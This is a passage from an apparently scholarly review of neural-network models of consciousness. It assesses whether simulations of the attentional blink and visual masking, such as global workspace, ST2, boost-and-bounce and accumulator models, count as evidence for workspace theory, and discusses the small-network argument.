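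Tuning weakens the evidence further. Suppose a modeller keeps adjusting the settings until the network fits, and this search would succeed 95% of the time whether or not human brains work the way the theory describes. Finding a fit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.95, or 1, and should not change anyone's confidence in the theory. Dehaene and Changeux do not report such a search, but some of their key settings have no stated source, so a reader cannot easily estimate how often such a search would have failed.

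The same arithmetic applies to the argument that one workspace network explains several effects. Likelihood ratios multiply if the effects are independent, so five effects with a ratio of 1.125 each give a combined ratio of 1.8, which raises a probability of 50% to 64%. It would take thirteen such effects to provide stronger evidence than a single effect with a ratio of 4.5. In practice, the effects are unlikely to be independent. If a rival network also contains inhibition between competing stimuli, and that inhibition produces several of the effects, the second and third matches add very little to the first.

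Roberts and Pashler even claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seems to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe answered with six proposed counterexamples, three from psychology and three from other fields, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler call the psychological examples flawed but accept the other three as good practice, because it was clear in those cases how the theory limited the possible outcomes. Kepler's theory, for example, excluded most conceivable planetary paths by requiring an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so observations could easily have contradicted it.

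A good fit can therefore count as evidence when the theory could plausibly have failed the test. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, calls this a strong test. To test a workspace network this way, a modeller could run it across the whole range of biologically reasonable settings, record which blink curves never appear, and check whether people could plausibly have produced one of those curves. Sergent and Dehaene's visibility ratings come closest to such a test, because people's ratings of T2 might well have declined gradually during the blink.

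### Consciousness in a handful of neurons

Another argument that the signatures are easy to reproduce starts from the theories. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, asked how small a network could be and still meet the conditions of several proposed explanations of consciousness.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small network that has it |
|---|---|
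| Recurrent processing | Two neurons connected to each other |
| Synchronised or oscillating activity | Three interconnected neurons firing together |
| A loop between perception and action | A thermostat, modelled as one sensory neuron and one output neuron |
| Competition with a single winner, stabilised by feedback | Three competing neurons, three input neurons and one that controls vigilance |
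| Complexity, as loosely connected clusters with many internal states | Nine neurons in three groups of three |

Almost nobody believes that these networks are conscious. Herzog and colleagues conclude that the proposed conditions may be necessary for consciousness but cannot be sufficient, and that each theory is incomplete.

The nine-neuron network is an answer to people who think that complexity makes the difference. Each neuron has a state described by p bits, so it can be in any of 2^p states. The three neurons in a group settle the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on. They agree on all p bits after

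100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 × (1 − 2^(−p)) milliseconds,

which is always less than 200. With ten bits, each neuron has 1,024 possible states and the group agrees in 199.8 milliseconds. Since the connections between groups can be as weak as one likes, the network scores highly on the measure of complexity that Tononi and Edelman proposed in 1998. Real neurons could not do this, because the tenth vote takes only a fifth of a millisecond. However, the example is enough to show that the measure itself does not exclude tiny networks.

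Herzog and colleagues argue that other additions fail for similar reasons. A few more neurons that send an extra input can provide attention. Adding cognition does not help, because a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 faster than most people and is presumably unconscious. Adding size does not help either, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, has no obvious advantage over a chain of three.

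Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) included the argument in a checklist that they applied to 13 theories in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*. A theory must explain cases, such as masking, in which the same kind of stimulus is sometimes conscious and sometimes not. It must be experimentally testable even though different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. It must also deal with small networks and identify which systems other than awake humans are conscious. Workspace theory does well on everything except small networks. Doerig and colleagues point out that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace meet its conditions, yet its supporters usually do not regard such a network as conscious.

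They also describe a converse problem with large systems. If a few neurons can form a workspace, a human brain contains billions of overlapping workspaces, and the theory needs a rule to decide which of them is responsible for the single consciousness that people seem to have. Even the immune system could count as a workspace, since it has specialised parts and signals that reach all of them.

In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and what the person sees switches between the two every few seconds. A six-neuron network published in 2003 accounts for the switching. Doerig and colleagues call it a model of rivalry and "not a model of consciousness". In their view, a theory of consciousness has to identify what all such cases have in common. By this standard, a network that reproduces the attentional blink explains the blink, but its designers need a further argument to connect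 it with conscious access.

The checklist's requirement about identical behaviour comes from the unfolding argument. Any recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart that turns the same inputs into the same outputs to any desired accuracy. The blink curve relates stimuli to responses, so a feedforward network could in principle reproduce it exactly. A behavioural match therefore cannot establish that a system has the recurrence on which ignition depends. Doerig and colleagues aim this argument at theories that identify consciousness with a particular causal structure. They exempt workspace theory because many kinds of mechanism can broadcast. The argument is also weaker when applied to ignition itself, because two networks with identical outputs can differ in their internal activity, which researchers can record.

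### How theorists replied

The checklist drew a series of published replies. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) rejects most of the criteria as biased because they compare systems by what the systems do, whereas empirical theories of consciousness are about mechanisms. It proposes asking how much a mechanism explains instead. *The hard problem makes the easy problems hard* (2021) argues that researchers cannot set philosophical questions aside and simply measure, because collecting data on consciousness already involves taking a position on those questions. If these replies are right, the checklist is a poor way to rank theories, but neither objection explains why a five-neuron workspace would not be conscious.

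In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau answer the small-network argument more directly, in defense of a different theory, perceptual reality monitoring. On this theory, a perception is conscious when a mechanism in the brain classifies the sensory activity as a reliable sign of something in the world. Michel and Lau argue that a handful of neurons could not do this, because the mechanism has to distinguish signal from noise, and activity caused by a stimulus from activity generated within the brain. Most importantly, it has to pass the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. They thought no AI system of the time met this description, whatever its size.

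Michel and Lau also think that Doerig and colleagues apply the test unevenly. For example, attention schema theory holds that people attribute consciousness to themselves because the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention. In their checklist, Doerig and colleagues clear this theory of the small-network problem on the grounds that such a model needs a fair amount of complexity, but Michel and Lau suspect that relatively simple artificial agents could model their own attention to some degree. Doerig and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that the problem could return if someone defined the modelling of attention precisely. They also see a general pattern in which theories with exact mechanisms imply that tiny networks are conscious, while theories with vague mechanisms avoid this implication by not making detailed predictions.

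Naccache (2020) replied on behalf of workspace theory in *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories*. He welcomed the theory's good results on the checklist and maintained that it could also answer the small-network argument.

Workspace theorists have one good answer, which resembles Michel and Lau's. A network of two peripheral neurons and a small workspace cannot report or reason, so by definition nothing in it is consciously accessed, and the theorist can exclude it without inventing a new rule. The small-network argument is stronger against theories of phenomenal consciousness, where people have only intuitions about what a few neurons might feel. But the answer commits the theorist to a further condition, that broadcast counts only if it reaches the right kinds of processors. The theorist then has to specify which kinds, and how many of them a system needs.

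### What simple models can test

Albantakis (2025) objects to this missing specification in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*. The paper discusses models that strip a system down to the few features a theory treats as essential. Physicists use the Ising model this way. It represents a magnet as a grid of units that point up or down and respond only to their neighbours, and it still captures the sudden loss of magnetisation at a critical temperature.

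Albantakis argues that toy models are useful in the study of consciousness because building one forces a theorist to turn a phrase such as "global workspace" into a definite mechanism. The theorist may then find that the idea is incoherent or has consequences nobody had noticed. But a toy model cannot show that the theory is true, because nobody can check whether the model is conscious. Theories can be validated only through human experience, starting with healthy adults who can report it.

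Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a certain kind of irreducible causal structure in a physical system. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of units, so the theory's supporters work mostly with networks of three to six units that are either on or off. Work on these networks has shown that, if the theory is correct, changing the connections in the relevant part of a brain should change experience even when the activity stays the same. Researchers can then test this prediction in people.

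On this view, a simulated blink contributes to the likelihood ratio by showing what workspace theory implies. Even if only human data can confirm the theory, simulations could still count against it. If no plausible workspace network ever produced a blink, either the theory would be wrong about the blink or something else in the brain would have to cause it.

Albantakis thinks the existing workspace simulations were built to model particular brain phenomena, such as ignition, long-distance correlations and the P3, rather than to find the smallest mechanism that would be sufficient for consciousness. As a result, she argues, workspace theory still lacks a clear set of necessary and sufficient conditions. She borrows the philosopher Jonathan Birch's distinction between a cautious and an ambitious reading of the theory. On the cautious reading, the theory is only that broadcast across the brain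 is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults. It doesn't cover infants, patients with severe brain damage, animals or machines. On the ambitious reading, any system in which specialised modules compete for access to a workspace that can broadcast is a candidate for consciousness. But workspace theorists have no formal method for deciding whether an arbitrary system contains a workspace, or exactly what counts as broadcasting.

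A large workspace may contain smaller ones that also meet the conditions, and global workspace theory has no rule for choosing between them. It is also unclear how a system's experience would depend on the size of its workspace. If only inputs and outputs matter, a lookup table listing the correct response to every possible input might meet the conditions too, and Albantakis asks what behaviour would show that it did.

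Some computer scientists have tried to supply the missing definition. The Conscious Turing Machine, which Blum and Blum introduced in 2021, is a deliberately minimal formal version of Baars's theory. It includes an internal language, Brainish, in which the parts of the machine exchange inner speech and sensations. Albantakis considers it a true toy model, but notes that its designers have not worked out Brainish in detail or specified precisely what the feeling of consciousness is.

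Albantakis has a stake in this dispute, because the theory she favours does state exact conditions. That has not persuaded critics such as Doerig and colleagues, who consider its criterion at least partly arbitrary and note that its supporters accept that two recurrently connected neurons are conscious. Albantakis concedes that vagueness need not trouble a functionalist, who cares mainly about what a system can do. Still, her complaint does not depend on the merits of her own theory, because workspace theorists who say that a small network is not conscious are applying some condition and ought to be able to state it.

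### Is the model conscious?

Modellers usually add a disclaimer that their networks are not conscious, and as early as 1998 Dehaene and colleagues declined to call theirs a complete description of a conscious workspace. The disclaimer creates a dilemma for anyone who also holds that the mechanism explains conscious access.

If the mechanism is all there is to access, a network that faithfully implements it has access, however little content it holds, and the disclaimer needs qualifying. A modeller who thinks that experience is a further fact beyond access could say that the network has access but no phenomenal consciousness. Theorists who hold that access accounts for experience, as Naccache (2018) argues in *Why and how access consciousness can account for phenomenal consciousness*, would have to grant the network some rudimentary experience as well, or explain why access produces experience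 in people but not in the network.

If access requires more than the mechanism, the disclaimer is correct, but the theory should name what the model lacks. Albantakis doesn't object to extra conditions that explain something, but she does object to a minimum size or a requirement for living tissue if its only purpose is to keep simple systems out. Negro, in *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions*, suggests judging theories of consciousness by criteria drawn from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos regarded a change to a theory as progress if it led to new predictions, some of which came true, and as a patch if it only protected the theory from a known problem. By these criteria, a minimum number of neurons would be a patch unless it also predicted, say, how much brain damage a person could suffer before losing consciousness.

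A modeller might instead answer that a simulated brain is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. Supporters of integrated information theory can say this consistently, because they hold that a computer's causal structure differs from that of the system it simulates. Workspace theorists who, like Dehaene and Naccache, allow that a machine could be conscious by virtue of its workspace will find this answer harder to defend, because if the functions are what matter, a computer can perform them too.

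Bridewell and Isaac (2021), in *Apophatic science*, turn the dilemma into a research method. They use successful models to show what consciousness is not, as apophatic theology describes God by saying what God is not. A network that implemented every feature relevant to a theory of consciousness would rule that theory out. In *Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5* (2023), they give inattentional blindness as an example. A model that already had every feature relevant to a local recurrence theory would have eliminated that theory, and adding inattentional blindness might be a step towards eliminating workspace theory too.

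Michel (2023), in *Computational Modeling and Consciousness*, describes Bridewell and Isaac's idea as "refutation by implementation". The refutation works only if the model is not conscious, which a committed workspace theorist can deny. Bridewell and Isaac draw a parallel with GPT-4, whose skill at conversation they take to show that conversation was never a sufficient sign of intelligence. They acknowledge that many other people have instead become more willing to call computers intelligent. A successful model can therefore be evidence against a theory for one person and evidence of a conscious machine for another, depending on what they believed beforehand.

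Michel also suggests a way between the two sides of the dilemma. A theory might correctly describe what consciousness consists in even if consciousness can occur only in organisms with certain other capacities. These capacities would be background conditions, like the oxygen a fire needs, which a description of burning wood might not mention. A model without them could implement the theory faithfully and still not be conscious, and this would not refute the theory. But Michel adds that deciding which background conditions to model also depends on theory. The workspace theorist would still have to name them, but as requirements for access rather than parts of it.

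The theorists can give a specific answer for the 2005 network because, by their own account, it lacks the broadcast. That makes the disclaimer true, but it also means that the network shows several signatures without having access. Finding those signatures in another system is therefore not enough to show that the other system has access.

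## Models that produce the attentional blink without a workspace

By 2007 researchers had built at least six neural-network models of the attentional blink, and only one of them had a workspace. Bowman and Wyble's *The Simultaneous Type, Serial Token Model of Temporal Attention and Working Memory* (2007) presented one of the six and compared it with the other five. All five models without a workspace produce lag-1 sparing and a dip in reports of T2 followed by a recovery. The 2003 workspace simulation produces the dip but not the sparing. The blink therefore does not require a workspace. It is less clear how much of the wider human pattern these five models reproduce, and how complex they must be to reproduce it.

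### Competition alone produces a dip

Bowman and Wyble describe a mechanism simpler than any of the published models. The network's final layer is one where each active item inhibits the others. T1 reaches this layer first and suppresses T2, and when T1's activity fades, later targets get through. They regard the 2003 simulation, with its inhibition between competing columns, as a version of this mechanism.

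Like other simple accounts, the recipe does not explain lag-1 sparing. The layer also does not record which target came first, and it cannot hold the targets until the end of the stream, when people give their answers. If T1's activity lasted that long, it would suppress every later target, and the blink would last for the rest of the stream.

The timing of the 2003 curve is also wrong. Simulated accuracy returns to baseline when T2 comes 200 milliseconds after T1, whereas people need about 500. Simulated accuracy is lowest at 50 and 100 milliseconds, and T2 is spared only when both targets appear at the same moment, which never happens in the standard task. Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux took their settings from studies of monkeys and warned that these might not suit people, so it would be fair to stretch the curve with slower settings. But stretching it by a factor of 2.5, to put recovery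 at 500 milliseconds, would give lag 1 the accuracy now simulated at 40 milliseconds, which is still close to the lowest point.

Huang, Chella and Cangelosi (2022) gave their workspace agent a synchronisation mechanism to support lag-1 sparing. A workspace model can evidently accommodate the effect, but sparing in such a model is evidence more about synchronisation than about the workspace. *Don't look now! Emotion-induced blindness* notes that sparing depends on the stimuli, and that researchers typically do not find it when an emotional picture, rather than a first target, makes people miss what follows. A model of the standard task with letters and digits should still produce it.

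### Storing one target at a time

Bowman and Wyble's model, ST2 ("simultaneous type, serial token"), builds on Chun and Potter's two-stage account of 1995. An item's type is everything about what it is, which for the letter K includes its shape, colour and place in the alphabet. A token records only that something occurred and where it came in the order. The model stores a K in working memory by binding the type for K to the next free token. Two tokens can point to the same type, so the model can store both occurrences of a repeated letter.

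The first stage of ST2 processes several items in parallel. Each new item masks the one before it, so most items leave only a weak trace that soon fades. A filter passes letters and holds back digits. When a letter gets through, it triggers a burst of attention that lasts about 100 milliseconds and strengthens whatever is active in the later part of the first stage, target or not. The model usually can't store a masked letter without this burst. But while the model is binding T1 to a token, the binding units inhibit the source of the burst. T2 gets no burst during this time, and if T2's trace fades before the binding is complete, the model misses it.

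At lag 1, T2 arrives during the burst that T1 triggered. Both letters become strongly active and the model binds both to the first token, so it can report them but often gets the order wrong. Sometimes the model binds T2 to the token before T1 is strong enough, and T1 is lost. In Chun and Potter's experiments with letters among digits, people also reported T1 less accurately at lag 1 and judged the order of the two letters only a little better than chance.

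ST2 also reproduces what happens when experimenters remove an item from the stream. If a blank follows T1, nothing masks T1, so its trace is stronger and binds faster, and the blink shrinks. A blank two places after T1 has little effect on the blink in people or in the model. If T2 is the last item, its trace is strong enough to outlast the binding of T1. A missed T2 still activates its type, so it can prime related items. This fits evidence that people extract the meaning of words they fail to report.

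Bowman and Wyble then tested predictions on people. If sparing depends on a burst of fixed length, elapsed time should matter and the number of intervening items should not. One group saw a new item every 54 milliseconds and another group saw one every 94 milliseconds. In the faster stream, people could still report T2 at lag 2, about 100 milliseconds after T1, even though a distractor came between the targets. Measured in milliseconds, the blink followed much the same course at both speeds.

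The burst should also make T2 easier to report just after T1 than long after the blink is over, if all trials are counted and not only those with a correct T1. In the slower stream, the model reported T2 on 89% of trials at lag 1 and 86% at the longest lags, compared with 90% and 83% for people. In the faster stream, the figures were 75% and 58% for the model and 75% and 59% for people. The close agreement in the faster stream is partly due to tuning, because the researchers had strengthened the simulated input to raise performance above floor level, but the advantage for the early T2 comes from the burst.

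Their boldest prediction was that sparing would disappear if the task penalised people for mixing up the targets. In the test, each target was a pair of letters. If AB was followed by CD, the answers "CD AB" and "AD CB" both counted as errors. Correct reports of T1 fell to 20% at lag 1, from a baseline of about 65%, and T2 showed no appreciable sparing, so lag 1 was now the worst lag instead of one of the best, as it usually is. Only twelve people took part, but the prediction could easily have failed, and a theory in which both targets are processed well at lag 1 would not have predicted this result.

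### Other routes to the same curve

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2005) attribute the burst of attention to the locus coeruleus, a brainstem structure that sends noradrenaline to almost every region of the brain. As Bowman and Wyble explain the simulation, a detected target makes the locus coeruleus fire, which multiplies the strength of signals throughout the network. It then enters a refractory period and cannot respond fully to another target. T2 at lag 1 shares the boost triggered by T1, but a slightly later T2 gets none because it arrives during the refractory period. In monkeys, these neurons fire for about 100 milliseconds, peaking around 150 milliseconds after a target, and then seem to be inhibited for another 100. With that timing, the inhibition would end roughly 300 milliseconds after the target, well before the human blink ends.

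The simulation also wrongly predicts that a blank after T1 lengthens the blink, when in people it shortens it. The blank makes T1 stronger, and in the simulation a stronger T1 makes the locus coeruleus fire more strongly and lengthens its refractory period. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues acknowledged this problem and argued informally that a revised version could fix it.

The three remaining models in Bowman and Wyble's comparison lose T2 in other ways:

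- Chartier and colleagues (2004) put a gate in front of memory. Opening it for T1 slows the next check for a target, so the gate opens too late for T2 and the network stores a distractor instead. At lag 1 the gate is still open.
- Battye (2003) used conflict. The distractor after T1 benefits from T1's boost and competes with T1 for a response, and the network reacts by raising inhibition between responses, which shuts out T2.
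- Fragopanagos and colleagues (2005) added a monitor that treats attention to T2 as an error until the network has stored T1.

In all of these models except perhaps Battye's, T2 suffers because the system is still busy with T1 or recovering from it. Olivers and Meeter (2008), in *A Boost and Bounce Theory of Temporal Attention*, gave capacity limits and bottlenecks no central role, building instead on older findings that attention improves briefly after a relevant event. In their working model, a target triggers a boost, and in the usual stream the distractor after T1 is "accidentally boosted". The system responds with strong inhibition, the bounce, which closes the gate to working memory. If T2 directly follows T1, the boost goes to an item worth storing, and no boosted distractor triggers the inhibition. Their paper also reports an experiment that postponed the blink, which is hard to explain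 if the blink is simply the time it takes to deal with T1.

Zivony and Eimer (2021) place this model in a family that treats selection as a continuous process rather than a single stage. In such a model, "T2 failed to enter the workspace" at best summarizes the outcome.

*Too much control can hurt* (Taatgen and colleagues, 2009) explains the blink using threaded cognition, a theory of how people run several tasks at once. It attributes the blink to an overprotective rule that stops the search for targets while T1 is being stored, so someone without the rule would not show a blink. *An Individual Differences Approach to Temporal Integration and Order Reversals* cites evidence that some people show no blink, and that the blink may come from a strategy poorly suited to the task rather than from a structural bottleneck. The absence of a blink in some people is hard to explain if everyone's workspace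 holds one item at a time. A workspace theorist could answer that T1 occupies the workspace more briefly in these people, but would need evidence from their brain activity to show that this answer is not ad hoc.

### How little a fit can require

Amir, Nelken and Tishby (2017), in *A Simple Model of Attentional Blink*, reduced the effect to essentially one equation:

y(t) = min[(u ∗ h)(t) + n(t), y_B].

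Here u is the stream of targets, each represented as a pulse, and h is how attention responds to a pulse over time. The asterisk means that the responses to successive pulses add up. The noise n stands for activity in the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are more active when the mind wanders. The total, y, is the attention in use. When y reaches the ceiling y_B, attention is exhausted and the model misses T2.

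Targets close together produce overlapping responses whose sum can reach the ceiling, while targets far apart do not. This gives a dip and a recovery, but it would also make lag 1 the worst lag. Amir and colleagues avoid this by also assuming that, before the stream reaches the equation, each pulse spreads out in time and the sum of the pulses is clipped at 1. Adjacent targets overlap most, so clipping reduces their sum the most, and their responses may therefore stay below the ceiling.

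Amir and colleagues applied the model to a 2007 study by Slagter and colleagues of people who attended a three-month meditation retreat. After the retreat, the participants detected T2 more often, and T1 evoked a smaller P3b (a part of the P3 wave) on trials where they detected T2. Amir and colleagues searched for pre- and post-retreat levels of default-mode activity that would raise detection from about 60% to 80% and shrink the P3b by about 25%. They also required lag-1 sparing to occur with a probability above 0.2 both before and after the retreat. The model therefore did not predict sparing or the size of the improvement, since the search required both. The settings that met these conditions did reproduce the correlation between better detection and a smaller P3b.

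The model also makes predictions that Amir and colleagues left for future experiments. For example, before the retreat, T1 should evoke a larger P3b in the meditators on trials where they go on to miss T2. Amir and colleagues make no claim about consciousness, and their equation has no component that identifies, stores or broadcasts a letter.

Sohrabi (2025), in *Deep Teleportation*, used a simulated quantum circuit, which resembles the brain even less. The circuit has three qubits, units whose measured value is 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the operations applied to them. Sohrabi repeated one block of operations between one and 14 times and treated the number of repetitions as the lag. Random extra rotations represented masks. He ran each of the 28 conditions 1,000 times and trained a very small feedforward network to predict one measured bit from the other two. An output of 1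 meant "T2 seen" and 0 "T2 unseen". The results resemble human data from the 2005 locus coeruleus paper, with high scores at lag 1, a dip, and a difference between the masked and unmasked conditions at lag 7.

The resemblance depends heavily on the scoring. Sohrabi defines the percentage of correct reports as the absolute difference between the two probabilities:

score = 100 × |P(seen) − P(unseen)|.

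The score is 80 whether the network gives "seen" a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, although in the second case T2 was nearly always missed. At 0.5 the score is 0, whereas a person who sees half of the targets scores 50. This affects the unmasked condition, where the probabilities of "seen" and "unseen" swap around the third repetition. The score measures how strongly the output favors either answer over the other, and since the output oscillates as the blocks accumulate, a dip and a recovery are unsurprising.

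Sohrabi trained the network on the circuit's output, not on human responses, so he did not fit the curve to human data in the usual sense. But he chose what would count as lag, as a mask and as a correct report, and he notes that adjusting the rotations could bring the curve closer to human data. He also tested no new prediction. He describes the result as a simulation of conscious reports, not conscious experience. Even "conscious reports" is too strong, because a report of T2 should at least differ from a failure to report it.

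### Findings that separate the models

The table compares the main models on the standard curve and on two changes to the stream. In the last two columns, the entries for boost and bounce, and for the locus coeruleus model with several targets, are inferred from each model's mechanism.

| Model | Why it misses T2 | T2 at lag 1 | Blank after T1 (people: smaller blink) | Several targets in a row (people: little or no blink) |
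|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace simulation, 2003 | T1's sustained activity inhibits T2 | Missed | Cannot be tested, because the model has no masking | Not simulated |
| ST2, 2007 | Storing T1 holds back the burst of attention | Shares T1's burst and token | Smaller blink | Not modelled; the successor explains it |
| Locus coeruleus, 2005 | Refractory period after T1 | Shares T1's boost | Longer blink | Blink |
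| Boost and bounce, 2008 | A boosted distractor triggers inhibition | Receives the boost | Smaller or later blink | No blink |
| One-equation model, 2017 | Combined response reaches a ceiling | Clipping keeps the response below the ceiling | Left for later work | No blink, with an added assumption |
| Quantum circuit, 2025 | Output probabilities oscillate | High score after one block | Not simulated | Not simulated |

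The last column is the hardest test for models in which T1 uses up limited capacity. *Temporal dynamics of attentional selection in adult male carriers* describes a design by Di Lollo and colleagues that keeps the timing constant and changes only what comes between the first target and the last. People show a blink when distractors come in between but not when targets do, an effect that researchers call spreading the sparing. If T1 occupied a bottleneck for several hundred milliseconds, an extra target should make the blink worse.

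In 2007 Bowman and Wyble conceded that ST2 as it stood did not cover these results. They suggested that the burst of attention might fire again during storage, and pointed to a 1987 experiment in which people who had to report four items in a row did show something like a blink. Their successor model, eSTST, developed with Nieuwenstein, allows the burst to fire again. According to *Target Cueing Provides Support for Target- and Resource-Based Models*, each detected target in eSTST triggers a 150-millisecond burst, so an unbroken run of targets keeps attention high. The burst also helps a T2 that follows a distractor, if T2 comes soon enough, so the model still explains sparing at lag 2 in fast streams.

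Boost and bounce theory explains the run of targets without further assumptions, because no distractor triggers the inhibition. The fast streams are harder to explain. At 54 milliseconds per item, a distractor had already followed T1 when T2 arrived, yet people still reported T2 well. The theory can account for this if the inhibition takes time to build up. Amir and colleagues suggest that a run of targets might focus people on the task and so quieten the default mode network. They explain the finding that background music can reduce the blink in the same way. Neither result follows from their equation, and the same assumption could explain almost any condition in which people do better than expected.

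A simpler change is to remove the mask after T2, which greatly reduces the blink in people. ST2 reproduces this effect, but Bowman and Wyble note that the models by Battye and by Fragopanagos and colleagues do not, and that the 2003 simulation has no masks. The flexibility of the more successful models is also somewhat suspect. *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink* reports that the blink impairs perception as well as storage, which contradicts the idea that only working memory is overloaded. It then adds that theories such as eSTST "can be easily modified" to accommodate the finding.

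### When people can name a letter they barely saw

Visibility ratings raise a different problem, because a model can match people's answers without having anything that corresponds to seeing. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* (Bowman, Jones and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments in which people rated the visibility of T2 from 1 to 6 and then named both targets. Accuracy showed sparing at lag 1, but visibility fell steadily as the targets came closer together and was lowest at lag 1.

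They also measured how much people's answers revealed about the letter shown, using mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where X is the letter shown, Y is the letter named, and H measures uncertainty in bits. There were 21 possible letters, so perfect answers would carry up to log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. If ratings track what people take in, answers should carry more bits on trials with high ratings than on trials with low ones. At most lags they did, by a wide margin. At lag 1 the difference was small, so a low rating was a poor guide to whether the person could name the letter.

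To model this, Bowman and colleagues added a readout to ST2. *Fleeting Perceptual Experience and the Possibility of Recalling Without Seeing* had also compared this extension with human data. The readout averages activity in the later layers to give each target a trace. A target counts as experienced while its trace is above a threshold, but only one target can be experienced at a time. At lag 1 the model can store both letters together, but it can't experience T2 until T1's trace drops, and by then little of T2's trace is left. The model therefore reports T2 but scores it as barely visible.

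The researchers left the 2007 model's core settings unchanged and adjusted only the strength of the stimuli and the new readout, which is a good reason to doubt that the original model succeeded by overfitting. The agreement is only qualitative, though, because visibility falls more steeply in the model than in people. The model also has no letter identities, so the researchers could compare it with people on accuracy but not on information in bits. They built the one-at-a-time rule into the readout, so its success shows only that the rule is sufficient.

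The human result also needs more support. In Sergent and Dehaene's experiment, mean visibility was higher at lag 1 than at lag 3, the reverse of the pattern here. The tasks differed, though, since Sergent and Dehaene used a number word as T2 and did not ask people to name it, while both targets here were single letters that people could easily merge. Bowman and colleagues say they need more evidence before concluding that people can recall something they never consciously saw.

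If the result holds, it is a problem for the 2003 simulation, which uses the firing of T2's neurons in the highest areas as its index of whether T2 is reportable. That index cannot be high for naming and low for visibility on the same trial. But the result does not favour a model with no workspace at all, because to account for visibility Bowman and colleagues had to add a stage that admits one item at a time. They also suggest that the binding pool, the part of ST2 that links types to tokens, could implement a global workspace. In 2007 Bowman and Wyble had said only that conscious perception probably plays a role in storage. How far ST2 counts as a rival depends on whether a workspace needs broadcast, since ST2 links types to tokens but does not broadcast them.

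### The price of each part of the pattern

Inhibition, a refractory period, a busy memory and a ceiling on a sum all produce the dip in reports of the second target. The dip is therefore about as probable without a workspace as with one, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Lag-1 sparing requires one more assumption, usually a boost that lasts long enough to reach the next item. Most models without a workspace include such a boost and the 2003 workspace simulation does not, so sparing is, if anything, evidence for the models without one.

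Reproducing the full pattern takes several mechanisms. To produce the order errors, the loss of T1 at lag 1 and the effects of blanks, Bowman and Wyble needed a filter, a burst of attention, tokens and a mechanism to bind them, and they still had to revise the model for runs of targets. Neither the one-equation model nor the quantum circuit comes close without further assumptions. A workspace network that reproduced the full pattern with one set of parameters would be much better evidence than the 2003 curve, though it would still have to outperform eSTST, which has no broadcast, and boost and bounce, which does not depend on a bottleneck.

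## Other mechanisms for masking thresholds and inattentional blindness

Workspace theory explains masking as a failure to ignite, and inattentional blindness as the result of a workspace occupied by something else. Both effects can also be explained without a workspace. Naomi Weisstein published a neural-network model of masking in 1968, and at least three later models explain the same data by inhibition. Inattentional blindness has attracted fewer simulations, but decision theory already offers two explanations for why people miss an unexpected object.

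### Two shapes of masking curve

In the experiment by Del Cul and colleagues, the later the mask came, the more often people saw the digit. Many other experiments produce a U-shaped curve, in which people see the target well if the mask comes at the same time as the target or much later, and badly in between. *Effects of Temporal Integration on the Shape of Visual Backward Masking Functions* (Francis and Cho, 2008) gives an example in which detection was worst when the mask followed the target by 40 to 65 milliseconds. U-shaped curves are especially common in metacontrast masking, where the mask fits around the target without overlapping its contours. Masks that are much brighter than the target, or last much longer, tend to produce a rising curve like the one Del Cul and colleagues found.

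The U-shape shows that a mask does more than halt the processing of the target. If that were its only effect, a longer SOA would allow more processing and could not make performance worse, as Francis, Rothmayer and Hermens (2003) point out in *Analysis and test of laws for backward (metacontrast) masking*. The same reasoning applies to the 2005 workspace simulation, where a stimulus had to last a minimum time to ignite the network. If a mask merely cuts the stimulus short, delaying the mask can only make ignition more likely. Such a workspace can therefore produce the rising curve, but it needs some further effect of the mask to produce a U.

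### Evidence that accumulates until the mask arrives

The rising curve doesn't need ignition either. Suppose that a detector adds up noisy evidence for the target, so that after t milliseconds the total is

x(t) = vt + noise,

where v is the average rate and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t. The person sees the target if the total reaches a bound before the mask arrives and stops the process. The share of targets seen at a given SOA is then the probability that the total has already reached the bound.

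Suppose the rate and noise level are set so that the detector takes 48 milliseconds on average to reach the bound, with a standard deviation of 15. It then detects almost no targets at an SOA of 16 milliseconds, 15% at 33, 61% at 50, 88% at 66 and 99% at 100. Adjusting these two parameters is enough to produce an S-shaped curve much like the one Del Cul and colleagues measured. Because the detector either reaches the bound or doesn't, reports can fall into two groups even though the evidence grows gradually. The detector needs some way to hold its running total, such as a unit that excites itself or one whose activity fades slowly, but it does not need feedback between distant areas.

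*A two-region recurrent neural network reproduces the cortical dynamics*, a 2025 conference poster by Soto-Breceda, Faivre and colleagues, presents a more biological version of this idea. Its network has a sensory region and a decision region. The decision region integrates its input over longer periods and determines whether and when the network detects a faint stimulus. The network builds on an existing model of decision-making. Its neurons are 80% excitatory and 20% inhibitory, and each is represented by a firing rate instead of individual spikes. *Biological models of perception, conscious perception and decision at cellular scale* (2024) describes a related approach that extends Xiao-Jing Wang's 2002 network, in which competing groups of neurons behave much like accumulators racing to a bound.

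Soto-Breceda and colleagues compared their network with people being monitored for epilepsy through electrodes inside their brains. These people detected faces, rated their confidence and reproduced how long each face had seemed to last. The researchers report that the network reproduced the main behavioural measures. Activity in its decision region resembled fast (high-gamma) activity in the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, while activity in its sensory region resembled that of the inferior temporal cortex. The way the sensory region adds up its input over time also explains why more intense stimuli seem to last longer.

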